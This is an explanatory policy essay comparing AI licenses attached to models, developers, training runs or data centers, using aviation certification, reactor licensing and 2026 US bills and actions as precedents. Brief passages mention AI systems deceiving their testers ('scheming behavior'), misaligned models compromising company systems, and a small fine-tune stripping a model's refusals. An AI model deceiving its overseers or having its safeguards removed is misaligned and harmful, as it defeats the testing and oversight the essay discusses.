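# What an AI License Should Attach To: Model, Developer, Training Run or Data Center

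## What a license authorizes, and the four things an AI license could name

A license is a government's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Governments license doctors, banks, aircraft and power plants. In recent years, some legislators and researchers have proposed licenses for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Such a license would let an agency check a model before anyone trains or releases it, and stop the model later by suspending the license. The license has to name something, which could be the model, the company that develops it, the training run that produces it, or the data center where the computing happens.

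US practice in 2026 is less orderly. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models on criteria it had not specified, while three states had passed laws on developers' safety frameworks. The government halted two Anthropic models in June 2026 through an export-control directive, not by suspending a license, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

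### Permission and its withdrawal

The US *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text), which governs how federal agencies act, defines a license broadly as any agency permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter or other form of permission. The prohibition behind the document matters far more than its label. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit as an agency's discretionary permission to do what a statute would otherwise prohibit. The permission must rest on a statute, and a court can review it.

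They place permits on a spectrum between outright exemption and outright ban. General permits are near the exemption end and let everyone in a category go ahead unless the agency objects. Specific permits are near the ban end, and nobody may start until the agency has examined and approved an application. A rule that made developers seek approval for each large training run would create specific permits. A registry of models would usually require less of developers. Toner and Fist, summarizing workshops on frontier AI regulation, describe a registry in which developers file information about a model, and nobody may legally use, buy or sell a model that its developer has not registered.

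To stop a dangerous product without a licensing law, a government usually has to go to court and show that someone has broken the law or that the product has caused or threatens harm. A licensing agency can withdraw its permission, which makes it unlawful to continue the licensed activity. According to *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), a main reason for interest in AI licenses is that liability applies only after harm has occurred, and some of the harms people fear from advanced AI are severe.

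The agency still needs grounds, though these can be much wider than proof of harm. *Revocation, suspension, and modification*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule for licenses to export or import nuclear material and equipment, lets the Commission suspend a license over any condition that would have justified refusing it originally. Another section of the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to give the license holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to suspend or revoke. The exceptions are willful violations and cases where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. An agency worried about a dangerous model would presumably invoke the safety exception. Under the same section, if the holder applies for renewal in time, a license for a continuing activity does not expire until the agency decides, so an agency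 cannot shut a business down by delaying its decision.

Suspension takes permission away for a time and leaves a way to get it back. Revocation is permanent. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses both, and it has two kinds of suspension:

- suspensions for a fixed number of days, which punish a violator and deter others;
- suspensions of indefinite length, which last until the holder shows that it meets the standards for holding the certificate.

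The Federal Aviation Administration revokes a certificate when it decides that the holder is no longer qualified. Most holders can appeal, first to the National Transportation Safety Board and then to a federal court, but only after the agency issues its order. Indefinite suspension is the closest match for an AI model with a newly discovered fault, since the developer would repair the fault, demonstrate the repair and then resume.

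How much a suspension stops depends on what the statute forbids. If it forbids only unlicensed release, a suspension ends the release, but the developer may still use the model internally. If it forbids only unlicensed training, a suspension stops the training but does not affect models already on sale.

The law professor Richard Epstein attacked this agency power in the 1990s as an inversion of the proper distribution of power and a "racket" for administrative abuse. In the longer version of their article, Biber and Ruhl (2014) accept that the power is vast and ripe for abuse, but they think Epstein caricatured how permitting works, and they recommend general permits as a remedy for many of the concerns. They also point out that the cost of obtaining a permit is often largely fixed, which burdens small firms most and favors incumbents. Both worries apply to AI. An agency that can shut off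 a company's main product by sending a letter also has leverage over that company on other matters, and the frontier already has only a handful of companies.

### Trigger, licensed object and license holder

Debates about AI licensing tend to run three choices together.

- The trigger is the test that decides whether the rules apply at all, such as an amount of computing or spending.
- The licensed object is the thing that the license names and authorizes: a model, a developer, a training run or a data center.
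- The license holder is the legal person who must obey the license and who receives an order suspending it. This is always a person or an organization, since nobody can serve an order on a model or a building.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, creates no license, but it shows that a rule can be triggered by one thing and place duties on another. The trigger is a property of a model. The rules apply once someone trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (its training compute). The duties fall on the "frontier developer", the person who trained that model or has begun to. The text in AGORA's database entry, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. A developer whose group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year must also write, publish and follow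 a safety framework that covers, among other things, the risks of using its models internally.

A legislature could also do the reverse. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests a trigger based on the company, with sample wording that sets the threshold at $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. The paper would use that trigger to impose duties on the company, but a legislature could use the same spending test and require each covered company to seek approval for each of its models.

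Most of the argument about triggers concerns training compute, which Third Way, a US think tank, describes as the most common way for laws to define frontier models. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. Training compute is a practical trigger because a regulator can measure and verify it, and a developer can estimate it before the run begins, as the Institute for Law & AI notes in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. Dangerous capabilities can be tested only after training has produced something to test.

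A training threshold uses compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk, which is its weakness. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that performs better the longer it computes before answering. That extra computing happens after training, so a training threshold misses it. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and almost certainly fell below the 10^26 line. It is also unclear whether repeated work counts twice when a developer restarts a failed run from a saved copy, and whether the computing used to generate artificial training data counts. California has settled a related question by adding later fine-tuning and other material modifications to the original run's total.

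Any fixed threshold also gives people a reason to stay just under it. Toner and Fist compare this to the US rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many customers to split large payments into smaller ones.

These objections concern who the law covers, not what a license should name. A legislature could accept all of them, drop compute as its trigger, and still license models, training runs or data centers.

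### From data center to user

Smith divides the making of a frontier system into hardware, training and deployment, and notes that a license could attach at any of the three. Deployment needs dividing further, because a model's weights, the safeguards around them and the service users see can change separately.

Building an AI model starts with a data center, a site with power, cooling and many thousands of accelerator chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic that AI needs. The developer may own the site or rent space from a compute provider. Whoever owns or operates the site would hold the data-center license.

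The developer carries out a training run on those chips. The model begins as a set of random numbers. The developer's software feeds it tokens, which are short pieces of text or other data, and adjusts the numbers a little at a time so that the model's predictions improve. The software saves copies along the way, so a run can stop and resume. Further training then shapes how the model behaves and can add a good deal to its abilities. The developer would normally get a training permit before starting the run, and the permit would cover only that run.

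A training run produces the model's weights, a file of learned numbers that anyone with access can copy. Developers also make derivative models by training the original further, compressing it, merging it with another model, or training a second model on its outputs. A model license would attach to the finished model, much as an aviation regulator's type certificate approves an aircraft design.

Developers build safeguards around the weights, such as filters, monitoring, and rules that send some requests to another model. Different safeguards can turn one set of weights into several products. In 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. In Fable, a less capable model answers requests on some sensitive topics. Anthropic lifted the safeguards in some areas for Mythos, which went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. A model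 license would therefore have to specify whether "the model" means the weights alone or the weights plus a particular set of safeguards.

The last step is service. The developer loads copies of the weights onto chips, sometimes in a different data center from the one where it trained the model, and users send requests over the internet. Internal use works the same way, except that the users are the developer's own staff and software. If the developer publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own machines without the developer's service. A model license could cover this step by authorizing the model's operation, and a data-center license could cover it because serving a model also takes chips.

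A developer license would name the company, as a reactor license names an operator, and its conditions could apply at every step in this sequence that the company controls.

One system can also involve several licenses with different holders. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a license for the data centers where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one license to develop a frontier model there and another to deploy it.

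### Example – developer D

D is an invented company, with the kinds of assets that a real frontier developer might have.

- D owns Site A, a data center with 100,000 accelerator chips.
- D rents 40% of Site B, which belongs to another company. Site B's other tenants include a hospital group.
- D's main model, M, has 1.5 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). D trained it on 33 trillion tokens.
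- D sells M as two products with different safeguards.
- D also sells a smaller derivative of M.
- Two years ago D released the weights of an older model for anyone to download.
- D has a new training run half finished.

A standard rule of thumb puts training compute at about six operations per parameter per token. For M that gives

6 × (1.5 × 10^12) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations,

about three times California's line and thirty times the EU's. The estimate assumes that M uses all its parameters on every token. Many large models use only a fraction of theirs, and the count falls in proportion. If each chip at Site A sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the whole site would need about 86 days to train M. At two bytes per parameter, the resulting file takes up about three terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive.

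The four licenses would look like this on paper:

| Licensed object | What the license would name | License holder |
|---|---|---|
| Model | M, as one model or as two products; possibly also the derivative and the older model | D, although other people now hold and run copies of the older model |
| Developer | D | D |
| Training run | The half-finished run | D |
| Data center | Site A and Site B, separately | D for Site A; the owner for Site B |

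### Three tests

Suppose a regulator learns of a serious fault in one of D's systems. Three tests bear on what D's license should name.

Suspension raises the questions of whether the regulator can stop the dangerous activity without stopping much else, and whether D can then show that it has earned its permission back. The fault might lie in the safeguards of one product, in M's weights, or in D's security practices across the whole company. A suspension order could leave the same weights running in another product or interrupt the hospital group at Site B.

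If the weights are copied, does the license still give the regulator someone to order and something to stop? D has already given away its older model. Someone could steal M, and a customer could train a new model on M's outputs.

Nuclear regulators have traditionally issued one permission to build a plant and another to operate it. D's half-finished training run resembles construction, and selling M resembles operation. Internal use is harder to classify, because D can use a model for its own research before any customer sees it, and can even use an early saved copy while the training run continues.

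## Licensing the model, as aircraft designs are certified

People who want to license models argue that the danger lies in what a model can do, so an agency should test each model and approve or refuse it. A developer's record is a poor guide to the abilities of its next model. For example, Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and the model's hacking abilities prompted a presidential executive order in June, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The government was concerned about one model, whatever it thought of the company's safety policies.

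Supporters also prefer testing a finished model to relying on training compute, which is only a proxy for what the model can do. One stated purpose of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is to base regulatory decisions on "empirical testing". Refusing a license applies only to the model that failed, so the developer can go on selling its others. Copies of a model's weights are identical, so one examination can cover all of them.

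The idea once had industry support. Around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful frontier models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

### The aviation chain

Aviation is the closest precedent, because the FAA examines a design once and relies on that approval for every aircraft built to it. But an airline can't carry passengers without several more certificates, which different companies may hold.

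1. The type certificate approves the design. The manufacturer submits drawings, test reports and calculations, and the FAA checks them against its safety standards.
2. A supplemental type certificate approves a major change to a certified design, such as converting a passenger jet to carry freight. A company other than the original manufacturer can apply for one. Under the federal statute, in OpenJurist's copy, other people may use that certificate to alter an aircraft only with its holder's permission.
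3. The production certificate lets a manufacturer build duplicates of the approved design. The FAA first audits the manufacturer's quality system, according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*.
4. The airworthiness certificate covers a single aircraft. With it the FAA certifies that this aircraft conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. A manufacturer with a production certificate can get one for each new aircraft without making any further showing.
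5. The operator's certificate covers the airline. The FAA looks at its management, training and maintenance, and specifies which types of aircraft it may fly.

The details of the first step matter most for AI. Under the FAA's rules, published in the eCFR as *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, a manufacturer generally has to meet the standards in force on the day it applies, so it knows the target in advance. If the design has a novel feature that those standards don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions that give an equivalent level of safety. The manufacturer does its own inspections first, and may not change the aircraft between those inspections and the FAA's tests. The flight tests for reliability last at least 300 hours for an aircraft with a new type of turbine engine, and at least 150 hours for most other aircraft.

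The FAA must issue the certificate to an applicant that shows compliance, even if it dislikes the company or would prefer to wait. The certificate lasts until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it, unless the FAA sets an expiry date. The holder has continuing duties, including reporting engine failures, certain fires and other listed defects within 24 hours of determining that they have occurred.

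### What a model license would copy, and what it would lack

A model license would work like an aircraft's type certificate. The developer would submit a finished model with its test results, and the agency would approve it, probably with limits on its use. Type certificates similarly include the aircraft's operating limitations as well as its design.

The analogy is weakest on standards. Special conditions work in aviation because the FAA has a large body of existing rules against which it can judge whether a new safeguard is equivalent. An AI agency would have far less to compare with, and it would have to write special conditions for most of what it examined, because nearly every frontier model would arrive with abilities that no earlier model had. Testing is also harder because AI inspectors, unlike aircraft inspectors, have to allow for the possibility that the system deceives the people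 who design or operate it, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill calls "scheming behavior".

Production certificates would be almost unnecessary for models, because software copies a file of weights exactly. The FAA audits aircraft factories because aircraft vary from one to the next. An agency could check a copy of the weights by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The hash would not cover the filters and monitoring around the weights, and it would stop matching if the developer compressed the weights to make them cheaper to run.

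The lack of an airworthiness certificate is a bigger gap. Authority to operate an aircraft comes from the certificate for that individual aircraft, not from the type certificate, according to *Airworthiness*, a guide to US and European certification. The regulator can therefore regulate every aircraft of a type, wherever it is and whoever owns it. Model licensing has no equivalent certificate for each copy, and one would be hard to create because a large service starts and stops copies of a model all day. A legislature could get part of the same effect by forbidding anyone to use an unlicensed model, as in the registry that Toner and Fist describe. If the statute forbids only the developer's release of an unlicensed model, it does not bind anyone else who has a copy.

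A model license also has no equivalent of aviation's operator certificate. The company that runs a model decides who may use it, which requests to block and how closely to monitor its use. An agency could put rules for these decisions in the model license as operating limitations, but it would then be regulating the company's conduct through a document about a model. The alternative is a separate license for the company.

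### Bills that choose the model

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. His news release (Targeted News Service) presents the bill as oversight of the "most advanced--and most dangerous" AI development. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime for advanced models, in which developers need approval before release. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system. Private "independent verification organizations" would do the testing, so the government would decide based on evidence gathered by others. The FAA also leaves much of the testing to the applicant, but it can carry out any flight or ground test it needs to determine compliance.

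Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, a rival discussion draft, stronger than the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. By their account, the MONITOR Act requires approval for release but not for internal use.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, introduced in September 2025, comes close to licensing models but has no approval step. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that participation would be mandatory for developers whose systems cross a compute threshold. They would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting these requirements, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

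The program would test each system and give the developer a formal report on its risks. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could take part, receive an alarming report and still release the system lawfully. Although the program tests the model, the condition for deployment is the developer's cooperation. The sponsors seem to have intended the program as a first stage, since the bill would give the Secretary of Energy 360 days from enactment to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on certification and licensing. The program would end after seven years unless renewed.

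### Release-by-release approval in 2026

While Congress debated these bills, the Trump administration began deciding on releases model by model. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, gives this sequence:

- On June 2, the president signed the executive order on AI. It included a disclaimer that nothing in the relevant section authorized mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models.
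- On June 12, the Commerce Department issued the export-control directive that halted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos.
- On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners. OpenAI explained that the government had requested this and that it had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch.
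- On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch.
- In early August, the administration reportedly finalized a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but did not publish it.

The Center argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. After June 12, any developer that received a government request knew what might happen if it refused. The argument is persuasive about the pressure on OpenAI. The Center's claim that the administration contradicted its own order is weaker, because the disclaimer limited what one section of the order authorized, and the Commerce Department used a separate power.

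Like the MONITOR Act, the practice applies to the individual model. The government held back GPT-5.6 and then cleared it, while OpenAI's existing products stayed on sale. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's approach. But the practice lacks nearly everything that makes a type certificate predictable. A developer has no published standard to meet, no entitlement to approval if it meets one, and no license that sets out the conditions for regaining permission. In Biber and Ruhl's terms, the practice would not count as a permit, because no statute forbids the release.

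The Center is more worried about favoritism. An administration could give early access to one political party's committee and not the other's, or clear a company in which the president's family had invested while holding back its competitor. The Center accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

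Aviation law provides for staged launches. The FAA can issue a provisional type certificate before it has finished its work on the full one. To get a Class I provisional certificate, which lasts 24 months, the applicant must have applied for the full certificate, flown a prototype for at least 50 hours and set operating limits. An AI agency could copy this closely, with a list of approved users in place of limits on weight and speed. OpenAI would then have known in June how long the preview could last and what it had to show to end it. It waited only 12 days, whereas an application to certify a large transport aircraft stays valid for five years because manufacturers may need that long.

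### When a changed model is a new one

An agency that licenses models has to decide which changes to a model need a new approval. Developers and their customers often retrain, compress and adjust models. Requiring approval for every change would bring the agency more applications than it could handle, but if very few changes required it, a developer could get a low-risk model approved and then turn it into a very different one.

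The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing weights and adding a new feature. A developer could therefore make a substantial modification without altering the model's weights. However, the bill's rule for counting training compute uses the same phrase alongside fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which do alter the weights.

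The definition is also close to circular. A change is substantial if it requires a risk assessment, but somebody has to assess the change to know whether it does. The bill leaves the criteria to regulations, due within 180 days of enactment. Under the bill, each large developer would also describe its own process for identifying substantial modifications. That may be tolerable in the FRONTIER Act, because a developer that makes a substantial modification must only publish a report by the time it deploys the changed model. Under a licensing law, the developer would need a new approval, which would give it a strong reason to decide that nothing substantial had changed.

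Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The original developer's own later work on its model generally counts as part of the same model. This test is very practical because a company can apply it with arithmetic before starting work, but it misses modifications that remove a safeguard using little compute.

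D's model M took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, so a customer would cross the European line at about 10^26. That would occupy the whole of Site A for 29 days. Suppose instead that a customer fine-tunes M on 100 million tokens, and that M afterwards answers dangerous requests it used to refuse. By the rule of thumb for training compute, this takes

6 × (1.5 × 10^12) × (1 × 10^8) = 9 × 10^20 operations,

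or three millionths of the original total. Site A could do it in under 23 seconds. The customer would not become a provider, although the fine-tuned model might be far more dangerous than M. There is also an oddity in the guidelines. A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original compute of a model in the AI Act's highest-risk class uses a third of the Act's 10^25 threshold instead. For M, that line would be thirty times lower than the line for a customer who knew the true figure.

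The FAA classifies changes to a certified design by their effect on safety. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or any other characteristic that bears on airworthiness. Other changes are major, except for a separate category for noise. To make a major change, the certificate holder needs an amended or supplemental certificate, and anyone else needs a supplemental certificate. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to redo substantially the whole investigation, the applicant needs a new type certificate.

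This is the best of the three tests in principle, because it would catch the 23-second fine-tune, make the customer a license holder for the change, and leave D responsible for the original. But it is hard to apply. An engineer can calculate how a heavier engine will affect an aircraft's balance, and can often show that a change is minor without a test flight, but nobody can reliably predict from a set of fine-tuning examples how a model's abilities will shift. The agency or the developer would have to rerun many of the original tests just to decide which category the change belonged in. A practical rule might require a short standard set of tests after every change to the weights or safeguards, and a full review if the results moved by more than a stated amount.

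Aircraft certification also shows the risk of approving a design through a series of small changes. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX by amending a type certificate from 1967 instead of requiring a new one. The plane's new flight-control software played a part in two crashes that killed 346 people. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities found that the software was not evaluated as a complete, integrated function in Boeing's certification documents. An AI model that changes every few weeks poses the same risk, because each update might be minor while the current version could differ greatly from the one the agency tested.

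### Example – counting models

Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Like their predecessors, they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

Under the European guidelines these are one model, because Anthropic did no extra training to separate them, and Anthropic is the original provider in any case. Under the FRONTIER Act, offering the model with fewer safeguards looks like a significant change in how Anthropic deploys it, so Mythos would probably need its own risk assessment in a public report. Aviation's categories would probably produce one certificate with two approved configurations, each with its own operating limitations. That seems the most sensible result, because the agency would test the abilities of the shared weights once,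 and then test whether each set of safeguards suits the people who would have access.

D's products and some possible changes to them would come out as follows.

| Change | FRONTIER Act | EU guidelines | Aviation's categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| D sells M as a second product with fewer safeguards | Probably a substantial modification | Same model | Major change |
| A customer fine-tunes M for 23 seconds and it stops refusing dangerous requests | Unclear, because the customer may not count as having trained a frontier model | Same model | Major change, and the customer needs a supplemental certificate |
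| D makes its smaller derivative by compressing M | Still a frontier model, because M's training compute counts toward it | Same model | Probably a new type certificate |
| D instead trains the smaller model from scratch on M's outputs | A new model, which the bill covers only if its own training passes 10^26 operations | New model | New type certificate |
| D publishes M's weights | Substantial modification, by the bill's own example | Same model | No change to the design |

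The two rows on the smaller model show that coverage can depend on how a model is made. D could have two small models of equal ability, one covered by the FRONTIER Act and one not, because D compressed one and trained the other from scratch. Under aviation's categories, both would need nearly complete testing.

The number of licenses D needs also depends on the definition. If a license covers a set of weights, D needs three, one each for M, the smaller derivative and the older model it has already published. If a license covers a product with its safeguards, D needs four. D's half-finished training run needs none yet, because there is no finished model to approve.

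### Publication and the First Amendment

Licensing models may raise a serious free speech question that licensing aircraft designs does not. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and publication, and American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that require government permission to publish. Researchers publish model weights along with papers and code. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines deployment to include open-source release, so it would forbid some publications until the developer had cooperated with the government.

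Opponents of such a rule can point to the encryption cases of the 1990s. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a license before publishing encryption source code online. In 1999, a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it has little force as precedent. But in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

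The reply is that the government may regulate what weights do. People can learn from reading source code, but they can learn almost nothing from reading a file of a trillion numbers. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Under the less demanding test that courts apply to such rules, the government must show that the rule serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burdens speech no more than necessary. Preventing models from helping with biological weapons would be a strong interest.

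The objection is therefore strongest against a rule that stops a researcher from publishing weights, and weaker against a license to run a model as a commercial service. Even with a commercial license, an agency that refused a model because it gave useful instructions for a cyberattack would have a stronger case than one that refused it for its political opinions. The Center for American Progress fears that the present administration could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release, and notes that the administration has already issued an executive order against "woke AI".

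A licensing law that followed aviation's procedure would be easier to defend in court. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a prompt decision and prompt review by a judge when officials license expression in advance. Later cases also require narrow and definite standards, so that officials cannot refuse whatever they dislike. A law that published its tests, set a deadline and entitled a developer to approval if its model passed would meet most of these requirements. The unpublished framework of August 2026 would have much more trouble meeting them.

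## Licensing the developer, as reactor operators are licensed

Licensing the company would avoid most arguments about when a changed model becomes a new one, because the license's conditions would apply to everything the company builds. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for regulating at the company level, though they do not propose a license. They argue that frontier AI law should cover large developers and consider all their risky activities together. They leave open what the law should require, which could range from public disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear power, and say they may disagree with each other about the details.

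### Risks that belong to no single model

Some of the dangers that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe would remain even if every model had passed its tests. A developer might guard a powerful algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and uses it to train its own models. The developer might also hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check meant to prevent such sabotage. An inspector who looked only at the company's models could miss all of these problems.

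Models can also be dangerous in combination. In one of their examples, a developer has a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass a test alone, but together they could do serious harm. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model, even though a compute threshold could exempt each small model.

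If a developer uses a misaligned model to create new models or to watch for insider threats, the damage can also spread to the company's other systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. US law regulates drugs mainly product by product, but it regulates many financial services mainly through the institutions that offer them. Once a drug leaves the factory, the manufacturer rarely does anything that makes it riskier, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. AI services are more like financial services, since the developer has to keep monitoring them and responding to new attacks. The comparison is convincing for a model that the developer runs itself, but published weights are more like a drug, because the developer no longer controls what happens to them.

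Frontier companies and their budgets also change more slowly than models do, and legislators without technical training can follow the changes. This is partly why the two prefer their $1 billion spending trigger to one based on training compute.

Under a developer license, the company would also regularly disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the models it was training, storing or deploying. It would separately report any major decision likely to add substantial risk. D's duties would be the same whether it described its two products as one model or two.

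### What a license would add

A license would require a company to show that it is fit to do the work before it starts. Under duties alone, the company could start without approval, and the agency would act if the company broke a rule. For a frontier developer, being fit might mean having strong security around its weights and a chief risk officer who reports to the board, which Ball and Ramakrishnan mention as a possible requirement. The agency could set conditions for each company, approve or refuse a change of owner, and withdraw the license if the company stopped qualifying.

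Licensing would also give the company some protection. In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) complains that the federal government had to scramble to act under powers not written for frontier AI, with "no due process for the affected company". A license holder would normally have the protections of the Administrative Procedure Act, and even in an emergency it could challenge a decision made under a known statute.

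The banking comparison supports licensing more than the people who make it acknowledge. Before a US bank opens, it needs a charter from a state or federal regulator, which first examines its capital, business plan and managers. The charter authorizes the institution, which can then offer many products without a new charter for each.

A licensing law would need to cover companies based on planned spending as well as past spending. A trigger based only on past spending works for a duty to publish reports, but under a licensing law it would let a new company spend its first billion dollars before it needed permission. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording avoids this by covering companies that plan to spend more than $1 billion in the current calendar year as well as those that did so in the previous one.

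### The reactor license

The Atomic Energy Act makes it unlawful to possess or use a nuclear reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), apart from some government uses. Each operating license covers both a company and a particular reactor, so a company that runs ten reactors needs ten licenses, and a good record at one does not entitle it to run an eleventh. A license attached only to the AI developer would be broader, because it would let a qualified company build and run any number of models.

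A license can also name several companies and give them different authority. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, Southern Nuclear is licensed to operate the reactors, while Georgia Power and the other owners are licensed only to possess them. An AI license could similarly give a developer and its compute provider different authority.

The statute lets the NRC ask about an applicant's technical and financial qualifications, its citizenship and even its "character". In practice, the main requirements are:

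- technical qualification, including the company's organization and the training of its staff;
- enough money to run the plant safely, although the NRC does not require this finding for an electric utility, which can recover its costs through the rates it charges;
- funds to decommission the plant at the end of its life;
- limits on foreign ownership, which Congress relaxed in 2024 for many companies from allied countries and India.

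The financial test is relevant to AI because a developer that runs short of money might cut its security team while it still holds the weights of a dangerous model.

Nobody can transfer a reactor license without the NRC's written consent. This includes indirect transfers, such as the sale of a parent company. The NRC had to approve the change of control before the energy company Exelon could spin off its power plants as Constellation in 2022, even though the same subsidiary went on running the reactors under a new name. Lenders may take a mortgage on a reactor, but they cannot take possession of it until the NRC licenses them or approves a transfer. By contrast, if D went bankrupt, its creditors could try to seize and sell M's weights.

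OpenAI's 2025 restructuring shows what such a rule would add. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and obtained some safety commitments, but they had that role because a charity controlled the business. They would not have had it if an ordinary company had changed hands.

The NRC licenses the individuals who handle a reactor's controls, whom its rules call "operators", separately from the company. Operators must pass a written exam, an operating test and a medical examination. Each license lasts six years and covers only the plants it names. The company may let only licensed operators, or trainees under their supervision, handle the controls. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after operators slept on duty.

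An AI agency could license the staff who can copy weights or switch off monitoring. That would address insider sabotage more directly than licensing the company. It would be harder to administer than at a nuclear plant, where the controls are in one room. Many employees of an AI developer can change important code, and developers are trying to automate much of that work.

Reactor rules on changes also suit a developer license. A company may alter its plant on its own judgment unless the change affects the license's technical specifications or fails one of eight tests. For example, it needs approval for a change that would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident covered in its safety analysis, or create the possibility of a different type of accident. At least every two years, it must report the changes it made without approval, which is close to the periodic reporting that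 Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. Letting a company judge its own changes relies on its competence, which is one reason to examine the company first. But engineers at a nuclear plant can judge a change against a detailed analysis of possible accidents, and AI developers have nothing as complete.

### How current texts define the developer

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the state laws on frontier AI require developers to apply for a license. But they define which companies they cover, and a licensing law would have to do the same.

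The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which also covered workforce development and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Three Republicans and three Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives sponsored the July version. It has three tiers, and each adds duties to those of the tiers below. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the tiers as follows.

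| Tier | Test | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model it deploys; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an annual independent audit; register with the Commerce Department |
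| Very large frontier developer | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Retain a licensed verification organization for ongoing assessment |

The tests for the upper tiers include affiliates' revenue and spending. The top tier has roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that auditors check whether a large developer follows its chosen framework, while the verification organization judges whether a very large developer's safety practices are adequate.

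The spending test in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company treats it in its accounts. A developer that buys chips for training would therefore count the full price when it pays, rather than spreading it over several years. The definition does not list the cost of serving customers. Oddly, spending more on security and testing moves a company toward a higher tier.

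Under the bill, the Commerce Department licenses only the verification organizations. It must first find that an organization is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate, and it must revoke the license if, for example, new technology makes those methods obsolete. A legislature could copy much of this structure to license developers.

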